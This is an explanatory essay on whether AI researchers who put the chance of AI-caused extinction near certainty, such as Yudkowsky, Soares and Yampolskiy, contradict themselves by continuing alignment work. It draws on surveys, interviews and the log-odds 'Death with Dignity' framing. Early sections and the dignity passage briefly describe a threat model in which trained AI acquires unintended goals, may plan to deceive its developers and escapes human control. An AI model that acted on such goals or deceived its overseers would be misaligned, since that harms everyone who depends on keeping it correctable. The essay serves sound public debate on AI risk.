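# Does continued technical work by near-certain AI pessimists show that they expect better odds than they state?

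## Who the near-certain pessimists are and what work they do

A few people who study artificial intelligence say that it will almost certainly kill everyone, and some of them have spent years on research meant to prevent that. Critics argue that nobody works on a problem they truly believe is hopeless, so these people must expect better odds than they state. Defenders reply that a person can have good reasons to work on something that will probably fail.

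In this dispute, *doom* means human extinction, or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's future, caused by AI. A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim. For example, someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 50% in heads. People in the field call their credence in doom their "p(doom)". *Technical alignment work* is research meant to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, for example by finding training methods that still work in new situations or tools for examining what happens inside a model. It does not include policy work, protest or public communication, even when the same people do them for the same reasons. *Frontier labs* are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

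The charge of contradiction fits some people much better than others. *Near-certain pessimists* state a probability of doom of about 90% or more. *High-estimate researchers* state one between about 10% and 90%, and most of the lab employees who have given numbers belong here, usually toward the lower end. Someone who states 99% has to explain why she keeps working to prevent doom, while someone who states 20% expects the world to survive and can work to lower the risk without contradiction.

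### Why some people expect alignment to fail

The best-known case for near-certainty comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and Nate Soares, its president. They set it out in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Kraus (2025) summarises it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Developers make an AI model by running a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read those numbers to see what the model will do next. They argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to act as if it wants things, which need not be what its developers intended, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction but left them craving ice cream. Developers can notice this fault in a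 weak system and try again, but a serious fault in a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything, might become apparent only once nobody could stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to build a superintelligence well before anybody knows how to get its goals right. Kraus thinks the argument leaves too much open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would actually win, and what people will do beforehand, including with the help of earlier AI systems.

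### The people who state 90% or more

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, ranks well-known people by their stated figures in its *List of p(doom) values*. For scale, the list also includes familiar dangers, such as ten pulls of the trigger in Russian roulette, which would kill the player about 84% of the time (one bullet, six chambers, a fresh spin before each pull). Only Roman Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky rank above that entry.

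Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his figure as 99.99%. In an interview on 1 September 2026, the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked whether he had changed his 99%. He answered that the figure "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He compared the odds of building one to those of building a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would put at zero, and said that the individual nines do not measure anything. Yampolskiy argues that no amount of skill would be enough, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity is nowhere near the skill the problem demands.

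Yampolskiy's number is therefore conditional on somebody building general superintelligence. He wants a permanent ban and thinks that not building it is easy in principle, but he also expects the labs to start having AI improve itself around 2027. If he gave a lasting ban a one in five chance (an illustrative figure, not one he has stated), his overall credence in doom would be about 80%, which is below the line for near-certainty.

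Yudkowsky's figure is less well sourced, because it comes from another person's memory of a conversation. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, recalled in a profile reprinted as DT Next's *DoomsdAI* that at their first meeting Yudkowsky told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him. The profile dates from around the book's publication in 2025, so the remark is older than that. In writing, Yudkowsky avoids such numbers. The forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he complains that people trade them like a "weird astrological sign". He says that two people with the same number may have wildly different pictures of how things work, and that the useful figure is the chance of doom given a particular course of action.

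A reader in that discussion blamed him for the habit, pointing to a post of 1 April 2022 in which Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Yudkowsky replied that the post was about fighting for changes in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. On this scale, going from 1 chance of survival in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 is about as large a step as going from even odds to 2 to 1.) He is right that a change in log-odds doesn't tell us the starting point. But as Kraus notes, he also called survival "unattainable" in that post. Together with the remark to Roose, this is hard to read as putting the chance that humanity does not survive below 90%.

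It is harder to tell whether Soares is near-certain. His most recent figure comes from a podcast, which Gioino (2026) reported in October 2026 in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Asked whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years, he agreed, saying it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". Someone unsure whether superintelligence will take five years or twenty could say 50% for the decade and 95% in total, so Soares could be near-certain, but he did not say so in this answer. In the same interview he said that he does not think the outcome is inevitable. He is much surer of what would happen if superintelligence existed, and compared it to playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he knows who will win but not which piece will deliver checkmate.

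The three men thus share a near-certainty about what follows if companies go ahead as they are going, and leave more room for the possibility that someone stops them. MIRI's own statement of its position has the same shape. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, with Soares and Yudkowsky among the co-authors, call human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and then say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. A critic who holds a person's work up against "99%" needs to know which of the two probabilities the 99% was. (Some people also distinguish the number their own arguments yield from the one they hold after allowing for being wrong.)

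### How rare the view is

The best evidence on technical researchers specifically is old. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Bensinger (2021) reported on a survey he had sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely they thought it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical safety research, and how likely they thought the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Of the 27 respondents who said they did, or had done, a lot of technical safety research, 3 gave an answer above 80% to at least one question, so at most three could have met the 90% threshold for near-certainty. At least two of those three worked at MIRI. Nine of the 27 gave an answer of 66% or higher to at least one question.

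MIRI respondents to a 2021 survey gave estimates that on average fell short of near-certainty, though people often speak of MIRI as though its whole staff shared Yudkowsky's outlook. A comment on the forum page *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* breaks the answers down by employer. On the question about too little safety research, respondents who named MIRI as their workplace averaged 70%, with a median of 80%, while those who did not averaged about 19%, with a median of 10%. The MIRI figures come from only five of the 17 people there who received the survey. Readers discussing the results also wondered whether publicity had drawn in people with lower estimates, and whether knowing that the survey came from someone at MIRI had swayed the answers.

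In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on extinction risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The highest answer was 95%, so at least one near-certain pessimist took part, but only nine people gave 70% or more. These figures cover more than extinction, and one respondent thought disempowerment quite likely but put extinction itself below 10%.

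Neither sample is neutral. People who attend such a summit worry about AI more than machine learning researchers in general, for whom PauseAI lists median estimates of 5% to 10% in 2023. But the summit may also have had few people from the camp around MIRI, where near-certainty is most common, since one attendee judged that only about half of the field's main camps had a decent presence. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so they cannot show whether near-certainty has spread since 2021. In both, only a small minority held that view.

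Near-certainty is rare even among people known for predicting doom. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger and defends Yudkowsky on it, puts his own figure at 50% in the title of an episode. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, said in April 2024 that he thought the risk was more than 50%, as Bensinger and colleagues record, and more recently gave 10% to 20%. He told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Lohn (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that experts fall back on their best guesses because there is so little empirical evidence about catastrophe. These estimates are too rough to support conclusions based on the difference between 95% and 99.5%, but the gap between 15% and 99% is still too large to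 attribute to rounding.

### Who does which kind of work

The critics' argument covers at least three activities: doing research at a nonprofit or university, working at a frontier lab, and funding other people's research. The near-certain pessimists are spread unevenly across them.

All three men named above work at nonprofits or universities. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that he worked on controlling advanced AI for almost a decade before he concluded that it could not be done. He now publishes proofs meant to convince everyone else that it is impossible. This is technical research but not alignment work in the sense used here, because it aims to show that alignment cannot succeed, and it is consistent with his stated number. He is suspicious of colleagues who continue, and said that some people "get paid really well to keep working on it". MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work,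 spent years on technical alignment research and later turned mainly to policy and public argument. Gioino reports that when Soares was asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget, he said he would buy the chip supply chain and shut off the supply.

None of the three works at a frontier lab. People at those labs who put a number on the risk give a lower one. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relays a BBC report on Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares collect several other examples in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

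| Person | Position | Stated figure | What the figure refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Safety researcher, Anthropic | More than 10% (September 2026) | AI killing all humans within a decade |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 10% to 25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder, Google DeepMind | 5% to 50% | Extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
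| Jan Leike | Former head of OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, later at Anthropic | Between 10% and 90% | "p(doom)", with no further definition |

Nobody in the table claims near-certainty. Hubinger gives only a lower bound, and Leike gives a range so wide that it rules out little except near-certainty either way. Some lab employees may privately be near-certain of a bad outcome, but an argument about the gap between what people say and what they do has to start from people who have stated that view.

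Funding looks similar, since none of the three is known mainly as a funder. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is below the roulette marker on PauseAI's list, in the high-estimate group. The critics' clearest case is therefore limited to the technical research that MIRI did while its leaders already thought it would almost certainly fail.

### Stated and revealed credence

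Suppose a man tells his neighbours that the bridge into town is unsafe but drives over it every morning. His *stated credence* is the probability of collapse he gives when asked, and his *revealed credence* is the probability they infer from his driving. If he says the bridge has a 90% chance of falling this year and still crosses it every day without hesitation, they may fairly conclude that he does not believe it.

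They could also be wrong. The only other road may take two hours. By "unsafe" he may have meant a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse per year, which is terrible for a bridge but which a commuter could tolerate. Or he may be the engineer, driving out to repair it. A revealed credence is always an observer's inference, and it depends on what the observer assumes about the person's aims and alternatives.

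Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use the conduct of AI labs to infer what their executives believe. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they write that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, while AI executives quote double-digit odds of catastrophe and keep building. They add that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually anticipate can differ, and they suspect that many of these executives do not quite believe their own words. So the two best-known near-certain pessimists accept that people's conduct can be evidence that they don't believe the odds they state, and their critics apply the same reasoning to them.

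## The argument that continued work shows a lower credence

Written out in full, the critics' reasoning about the near-certain pessimists has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who put the chance of doom at 90% or more would think technical alignment work nearly worthless.
2. People who have better options do not spend years on work they think nearly worthless.
3. The near-certain pessimists had better options.
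4. They spent years on technical alignment work anyway.
5. So they do not really put the chance of doom at 90% or more.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them, and each has some support. For premise 1, suppose a researcher thinks humanity has a 1% chance of survival, counting everything that she and everybody else will do. Then all those efforts together raise the chance of survival by at most one percentage point. If 500 researchers shared the credit equally (an invented number), her own work would make the difference in at most 1 case out of 50,000. Premise 2 reflects how people ordinarily interpret each other's behaviour. If a gardener spent every working day for years on a tree that she said was dead, her neighbours would suspect that she had some hope for it. Premise 3 is plausible because people who can do this research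 could usually take well-paid jobs elsewhere, campaign for a ban on superintelligence, or spend more time with their families. Premise 4 fits MIRI's leaders best.

Premise 2 is a rule of thumb, so the argument can make its conclusion only probable. The argument also doesn't show how much lower the real figure is. If a researcher says 99% but believes 80%, the conclusion is true, but she still expects doom. With the same 500 colleagues, her share of the credit rises only from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,500. A critic who thinks the smaller share can't explain a career may find that the larger one doesn't explain it much better.

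### Lying, self-deception and numbers that do not guide action

Critics who accept the argument tend to conflate three accusations. A pessimist might be lying about her odds and privately expect better ones. She might be deceiving herself, thinking she expects doom while all her plans assume survival. Or she might sincerely state a number she worked out from arguments she finds convincing, but never use it when deciding what to do.

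To show that someone is lying, critics would need evidence that she says something different in private or gives different figures to different audiences. Most accusations offer only a motive. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that AI insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that when Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted his figure of more than 10%, many people took it for a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Anthropic was then weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

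Companies with a product have a commercial motive to exaggerate AI's danger. MIRI has no AI model to sell, and its leaders want nobody to build the technology they warn about, although dire warnings may still bring them donations and readers. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, also points out that Yudkowsky has published papers since at least 2008, when the subject sounded like science fiction, saying that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. This is good evidence that he did not invent the danger to raise a share price. It is weaker evidence that he believes the odds he states, because a person can warn for two decades that AI *could* kill everyone without thinking that it almost certainly will. It also doesn't rule out self-deception, since people can deceive themselves for a whole career.

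Evidence of self-deception would have to come from what a person expects when she is not thinking about the question. She might plan carefully for her old age and see no conflict with her stated view. The psychologist Paul Bloom and the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen raise this kind of point when they ask pessimists about savings and bets. A motive for self-deception would also help the case, and Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, suggests one. He thinks AI safety researchers enjoy imagining themselves as heroes in a war against the machines, where even defeat brings glory, and hide this pleasure from themselves. He nevertheless accepts that they believe in the danger. The pleasure could lead a researcher to exaggerate the odds of doom to herself, but it could equally keep a real believer working, so it can't be used to distinguish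 self-deception from real belief.

A pessimist could sincerely state a number that does not guide her actions, just as a philosophy student may sincerely conclude that nobody can know whether the external world exists and still look both ways before crossing the road. To show that a pessimist's number is like this, critics would have to compare her conduct at different times. If her estimate rose from 50% to 99% and her work did not change, the number probably has little effect on her choices. Whether this would establish the conclusion of the numbered argument depends on what a credence is. She has a credence of 99% if a credence is the probability a person sincerely reports after reflection, but not if it is the probability a person acts on.

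### LeCun's dilemma

The best-known accusations of this sort concern people who run AI companies. In 2025 a Threads user asked Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, whether Dario Amodei of Anthropic was an "AI Doomer". LeCun answered that Amodei was, but that he kept working on AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks). The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that LeCun explained this by saying Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and thought that only he was enlightened enough to have access to AI. LeCun added that Amodei was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

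Only the charge of dishonesty implies that Amodei expects better odds than he states. A corrupt man could believe his own warnings and take the money anyway, and a conceited man could believe that AI is deadly in anyone else's hands. If Amodei is deluded about the danger, he believes in it, which conflicts with the idea that he is pretending.

The larger problem is that Amodei is not a near-certain pessimist. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that at a conference in September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Fortune (2026) reports that he rejects the idea that an AI catastrophe is inevitable. He has also said that being called a doomer makes him very angry. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an interview in which he dismissed as "nonsense" some doomers' arguments that nobody can build AI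 safely, a position very close to Roman Yampolskiy's.

In the same interview Amodei gave a reason for building AI that LeCun's dilemma leaves out. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within the next three or four years. Amodei thinks that AI could bring such cures sooner, and that a company which takes safety seriously can push its competitors to do the same. He called it an "outrageous lie" that he believes only he can build AI safely, a charge he attributed to people like Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Someone who expects AI to go well three times out of four, and to save many lives when it does, can consistently work on it without privately believing that the risk is lower. His reasons may still be bad ones, because a one in four chance of disaster is a lot to accept on behalf of everyone else, and he profits from accepting it.

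LeCun's own estimate may explain why he saw so few possibilities. Axios notes that he considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. To someone who thinks the risk is tiny, estimates of 25% and 99% can both look like doomsaying.

### Either they take extinction seriously or they don't

In 2023, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a related argument about OpenAI in the thread *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, which advertised jobs on a team that would assess catastrophic risks from the company's models. The commenter asked whether senior managers would stop AGI research if the team concluded that stopping was the best way to reduce the risk, and later complained that nobody had answered.

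The commenter then wrote, "Either they take the extinction risks seriously, or they don't." The commenter argued that extra millions and prestige are no use to a researcher whose work destroys civilisation, so nobody who took the risk seriously could rationally let them outweigh it. In the commenter's view, OpenAI staff who say they do take it seriously are therefore "lying, or they're profoundly self-deceived".

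Another user, whom the commenter addressed as Sharmake, called this "inappropriate binarization". Sharmake argued that a person could think that progress in AI will help solve the problem, or even that faster progress is the best strategy for surviving it. The commenter replied that anyone who thinks this is not taking the risk seriously at all, because it amounts to saying that people get better at avoiding a precipice the closer they get to it.

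This reply keeps the dilemma by changing what it means to take extinction seriously. If that means wanting to stop AGI research, then people who continue the research do not take extinction seriously. But this is a disagreement about strategy, and it doesn't show what probability they assign to extinction. The precipice comparison is a fair criticism of the strategy, but an OpenAI researcher might answer it poorly and still sincerely believe that the risk is 30%.

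The step about money is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on the researcher having a choice between a salary and the survival of the world, and few employees have that choice. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares describe an engineer who thinks that everyone will probably die but that his own actions barely affect the odds. He thinks that if he resigned, OpenAI or Google would destroy the world anyway, and he would have given up an enormous salary in the meantime. One may think badly of him, but he could state 95% without lying or deceiving himself.

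His excuse depends on someone else building the technology if he refuses, and people in the thread disagreed about that. One participant thought no single company could solve the problem by stopping, because its rivals could carry on. The commenter who had posed the dilemma thought that if OpenAI publicly called AGI a mistake and invited outsiders to audit its halt, investors, employees and politicians would press the other companies to follow. A whole company could more plausibly influence its rivals this way than one engineer could, so a chief executive would find the charge of inconsistency harder to answer than his staff would.

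In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher and historian Émile Torres asks why the leaders and funders take part in the race to build AGI if they are so worried about it. Torres's examples include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who calls AGI by far the biggest risk of the century. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind, and later put $25 million into Anthropic and led its $124 million funding round. Another example is Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Summit, a conference where two of DeepMind's future founders spoke in 2010. One of them, Demis Hassabis, went from there to the investor Peter Thiel's house and got $1.85 million to start the company.

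Part of the answer, as Torres points out, is that many of these people believe someone will build AGI eventually, so it had better be them. Goedecke adds that many AI researchers expect the first superintelligence to stop all the others, which makes it vital that the first one be safe. Both explanations assume that the builder has a decent chance of getting alignment right. They can explain why a high-estimate researcher keeps working, but not why a near-certain pessimist does, because the pessimist thinks nobody has such a chance. The story about Yudkowsky suggests that he helped start the race, which is a serious criticism, but what he did in 2010 cannot show what he believed when he later gave a journalist the figure of 99.5%.

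### The claim that true believers would turn to violence

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. According to Goedecke, some people responded that anyone who really believed this would be bombing datacentres instead of posting on Twitter. People who say such things treat the absence of violence as proof of disbelief, though they usually do not want violence. They reason that if everyone is almost certainly going to die, any act with some chance of preventing it must be justified.

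Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only law can prevent extinction*, answered this argument after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He condemned the attack and argued that violence would fail however certain a person was of doom. In his analogy, killing puppies would not cure a child's terminal cancer, whether the parent was 10% or 99.9% sure that the child had it. He argued that if an executive or a researcher disappeared, someone else would replace them, and if one company closed, its competitors would buy the chips. Slowing AI research by 5% would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, just a little later. Yudkowsky thinks that only an international ban that governments enforce everywhere can prevent extinction, and that violence by individuals makes such a ban less likely because it frightens the public, whose support the ban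 needs.

On this view, a higher credence in doom gives a person less reason for violence, because someone who sees only one narrow route to survival has strong reason not to block it. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with people who feared nuclear war after 1945. They did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their fear, and they went on to build an international system that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

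Yudkowsky says that statistics show nonviolent movements to be more successful, which some of his readers disputed. One reader cited a 2021 analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which pooled experiments in which people read news reports about protests. Reports of nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports of violence had an effect close to zero. Another reader objected that such experiments don't measure what violent groups gain by intimidation. The evidence is less one-sided than Yudkowsky suggests, but a believer can expect violence to fail without having proof that it does.

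The argument from futility also creates a problem for Yudkowsky. If slowing AI research by 5% saves nobody, then alignment research that solves 5% of the problem may save nobody either, which is close to premise 1 of the critics' argument.

Believers can also refuse violence on principle. A commenter on the essay recalls that people asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked. He replied that he had not claimed it would be, and pointed them to an older essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". Most people accept limits of this kind. A doctor won't kill one patient for his organs to save five others, and her refusal doesn't suggest that she doubts the five are dying. Someone who believes murder is wrong whatever it achieves has as much reason to refrain at a 99% probability of doom as at 20%.

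Some critics expect only that believers should seem frightened. Wennerberg discusses a long post in which Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, put the chance at perhaps 20% that within a year AI would have left his readers dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. A *New York Times* reporter wondered what kind of mind could believe that and respond with a carefully worded post. Wennerberg says that he himself would be out of his mind with fear. He observes that nobody doubts the sincerity of the protest group Stop AI, whose members have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters and lived in homeless shelters to devote themselves to the cause. He thinks the researchers are calm because they believe a serious problem requires a cool head and have trained themselves to keep one.

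Outward calm is poor evidence that someone doesn't believe the odds she states, since many soldiers and cancer patients who face terrible odds appear calm. Extreme sacrifice is good evidence that she does believe them. Shlegeris's estimate of 20% is high among researchers but far below 99%, so his manner has little bearing on people who say 99%.

### Where the replies part from the argument

The replies that deal directly with technical work are aimed at different premises. Some defenders deny premise 1, that near-certainty makes the work nearly worthless, because even a tiny chance of success may justify a career when everyone's life depends on it. Others deny it because a researcher whose own arguments yield 99% can sensibly hedge by working on the possibility that those arguments are wrong. Defenders who appeal to comparative advantage deny premise 3, since a gifted mathematician who would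 make a poor campaigner may have had no better option. Premise 2 fails if people often stay in apparently hopeless work out of curiosity, loyalty or habit, because their choice of work then reveals little about their credence. MIRI's eventual turn to policy is evidence against premise 4, because the institute gave up most of its technical research as its hopes for it faded, which is roughly what the critics say a true believer would do.

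## The reply that a small chance of success is worth working for

The critics' first premise is that anyone who puts the chance of doom at 90% or more would think technical alignment work nearly worthless. Defenders answer that the value of an effort depends on how much it changes the chance of success, not on how high that chance is. Suppose one drug raises survival from 97% to 98% for a mild illness, and another raises it from 2% to 6% for a deadly one. Most patients with the deadly illness still die, but the second drug saves four times as many people per thousand treated.

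The size of the chance still matters indirectly, because it limits how large the change can be. At a 1% chance of survival, defenders have to show that a change of less than one percentage point is worth a career. Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this problem in his "Death With Dignity" post of 1 April 2022 by proposing a measure of progress that does not shrink as the odds get worse.

### What Yudkowsky recommended

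Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard. Since he thought survival was out of reach, he suggested that people working on the problem aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. One of his examples was Chris Olah's research on what happens inside neural networks. He expected that, at best, it would let somebody at DeepMind warn that a new system might be planning to deceive its developers. Managers would ask what to do about it, learn that nobody knew, and carry on because their competitors were close behind. Everyone would still die, but he thought it more dignified to die after such a warning than without one. He likewise defended MIRI's unsuccessful research, arguing that nobody could be sure beforehand that the problem would be too hard, so somebody had to try in case trying was enough.

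Dignity in this sense is more than a consolation, because Yudkowsky measured it by humanity's log-odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000,000 to 2 in 1,000,000 adds a full bit, though both round to 0%. Yudkowsky thought people found it hard to keep going because they saw such a gain as a step from 0% to 0%. Twenty bits would turn a one-in-a-million chance into roughly even odds. He accepted that enough dignity would amount to survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up.

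To the question of whether people who accept all this should stop trying, Yudkowsky answered, "Don't be ridiculous," since stopping would not improve the log-odds. But he said he had eased off himself. He had fought hardest when survival looked more like a 50% chance, had partly burned himself out, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. His reason was that effort matters more when the odds are nearer the middle. That he worked less as his estimate of survival fell is some evidence against the accusation that pessimists' stated odds don't guide their actions. However, this is only his own account, and exhaustion would have had the same effect.

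The date led many readers to wonder how much of the post was a joke. Rob Bensinger, the MIRI employee who had run the 2021 survey, answered in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He said the title was a joke, partly because a way of looking at a problem is not a strategy. He said the last answer, in which Yudkowsky assures a worried reader that the whole post is an April Fool's joke, was also a joke. According to Bensinger, the rest honestly stated Yudkowsky's views, although "0%" was a loose way of saying "very low". He also denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk. Critics can therefore take the post as good evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, but not as a statement that the chance of survival was exactly zero, in which case doubling it would achieve nothing.

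### Playing to your outs

Some readers found the phrase "death with dignity" depressing. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish grants for the sake of argument that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but the phrase makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player's "outs" are the cards that could still win her the game. If she is far behind and only tries to limit the damage, she will usually lose, so she has to work out what her outs are and plan for one to turn up, however unlikely that is.

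Ladish thinks that his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and that only the mindset differs, but the two mindsets could lead people to do different things. Someone pursuing dignity can do work that seems generally useful without any idea of how humanity might win. One reader compared this to tidying a program's code when you don't know where the bugs are. A card player who plays to her outs needs a particular winning card in mind, but she also knows what is in her deck, and nobody has such a list for AI. Several readers worried that people would mistake the few outs they could think of for the only ones, and ruin others while pursuing them. Ladish answers that people who have no outs should look for some, such as new alignment methods, exceptionally talented researchers or policies that buy time. One participant who defended his phrase admitted to knowing of no outs at present and to working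 on things that an out might require, which is hard to distinguish from doing generally useful work.

Another reader pointed out that, unlike a card player, for whom the narrowest win beats any loss, people outside a game have to consider what they would sacrifice to succeed. An action that improves humanity's chances by 2% might be worth a lot of pain, but the same action might not be worth it for 0.02%.

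### What the same effort achieves at different odds

Let *p* be the chance of survival, so that the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). An effort that multiplies the odds by *k* changes the chance of survival to

*kp* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

Suppose several years of work by all technical alignment researchers together would multiply the odds by 1.1. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one. The last column of the table multiplies the gain by 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive.

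| Credence in doom | Chance of survival before | Chance of survival after | Gain in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.8% | 0.83 | 66 million |
| 20% | 80% | 81.5% | 1.48 | 119 million |
| 50% | 50% | 52.4% | 2.38 | 190 million |
| 90% | 10% | 10.9% | 0.89 | 71 million |
| 99% | 1% | 1.1% | 0.10 | 8 million |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.55% | 0.05 | 4 million |

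The work achieves about 24 times less at a 1% chance of survival than at 50%. But the gain is also small for people who are fairly confident of survival. Somebody who puts doom at 90% should value the work about as highly as somebody who puts it at 10%, which is close to the figure some lab employees give. Critics who find it natural for a person at 10% to work on alignment can't object to a person at 90% doing so merely because her work adds too little. They have a better case against someone at 99% or 99.5%.

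Even if extinction is 99% likely, the work is still valuable when measured by expected lives saved. If 500 researchers shared the credit equally, each would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of preventing extinction. That is a tenth of the 1 in 50,000 limit in the argument for premise 1, but it amounts to about 16,000 lives per researcher, far more than a doctor could expect to save in a career. Counting future generations would make the number much larger.

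These figures depend on the assumption that the same work multiplies the odds by the same amount for an optimist and a pessimist. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post, who disagreed with most of its factual claims but liked the use of log-odds, described a model in which this is true. Suppose that humanity survives if the quality of its alignment research exceeds some threshold *T*. Nobody can predict that quality exactly, so let it follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with centre *m* and spread *s*. The log-odds of survival are then

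(*m* − *T*) / *s*.

Research that raises *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log-odds, wherever the threshold is. The pessimist puts the threshold higher than the optimist does, but they agree on how much the research has added. Another reader compared them to plane crash survivors swimming west towards land. One thinks the shore is just over the horizon and the other thinks it is a thousand miles away, but they can agree on how far they have swum.

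The logistic curve is a convenient choice, and other curves give different results. With a normal distribution, a small improvement in research still adds much less to the chance of survival when that chance is 1% than when it is 50%, but the difference is about 15-fold rather than the logistic curve's 25-fold.

If a 5% slowdown saves nobody, as Yudkowsky argues in opposing violence, then solving 5% of the alignment problem may save nobody either. The threshold model also helps with this problem, because if nobody knows where the threshold is, a small advance has a small chance of crossing it. But a small delay then has some value too, because it gives researchers more time. Yudkowsky can still say that violence would fail to cause a useful delay, or would make a ban less likely, but he can't treat every short delay as worthless while valuing every small advance.

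### Log-odds as a measure and as a goal

Log-odds work well as a measure of progress, but maximising their average can lead to bad choices. A commenter on the post compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% chance or a 1% chance. The gamble gives a better overall chance of survival, 0.55%, but its average log-odds are worse, at about −8.3 bits against −7.6, because falling to 0.1% loses more bits than rising to 1% gains.

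The same commenter noted that a person who maximised average log-odds might avoid learning the truth. Suppose she puts the chance of success at 0.55% and could read a report that shows whether the real figure is 0.1% or 1%. Reading it would lower her average log-odds, even though it would not change humanity's prospects and might help her plan.

Yudkowsky replied that in the long run people should maximise the absolute probability of survival. He recommended log-odds as a short-term guide, and compared this to a gambler risking only a fraction of his money on each bet because he expects to make many more. Once the chance of survival is high enough for progress to show up in ordinary percentages, people can go back to counting those. So the log-odds measure does not make work at 1% as valuable as work at 50%. Pessimists can use it to see that doubling a tiny chance is progress, and the table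 shows roughly how much that progress is worth.

### Going home or changing routes

A researcher could also quit and spend her remaining years with her family. If those years are worth the same to her whether humanity's chance of survival is 50% or 1%, while the rescue effort is worth 24 times less at 1%, then near-certainty strengthens the case for quitting, whether she works at a research institute or campaigns for a ban.

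One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that it would be more dignified to get other value out of the time left than to continue with something one truly thinks is futile. Bensinger answered that the next few decades of anyone's experience matter far less than the whole future of humanity. He thought that giving up feels sensible because people can't grasp how large the difference is, and that doing so would be an "arithmetic error".

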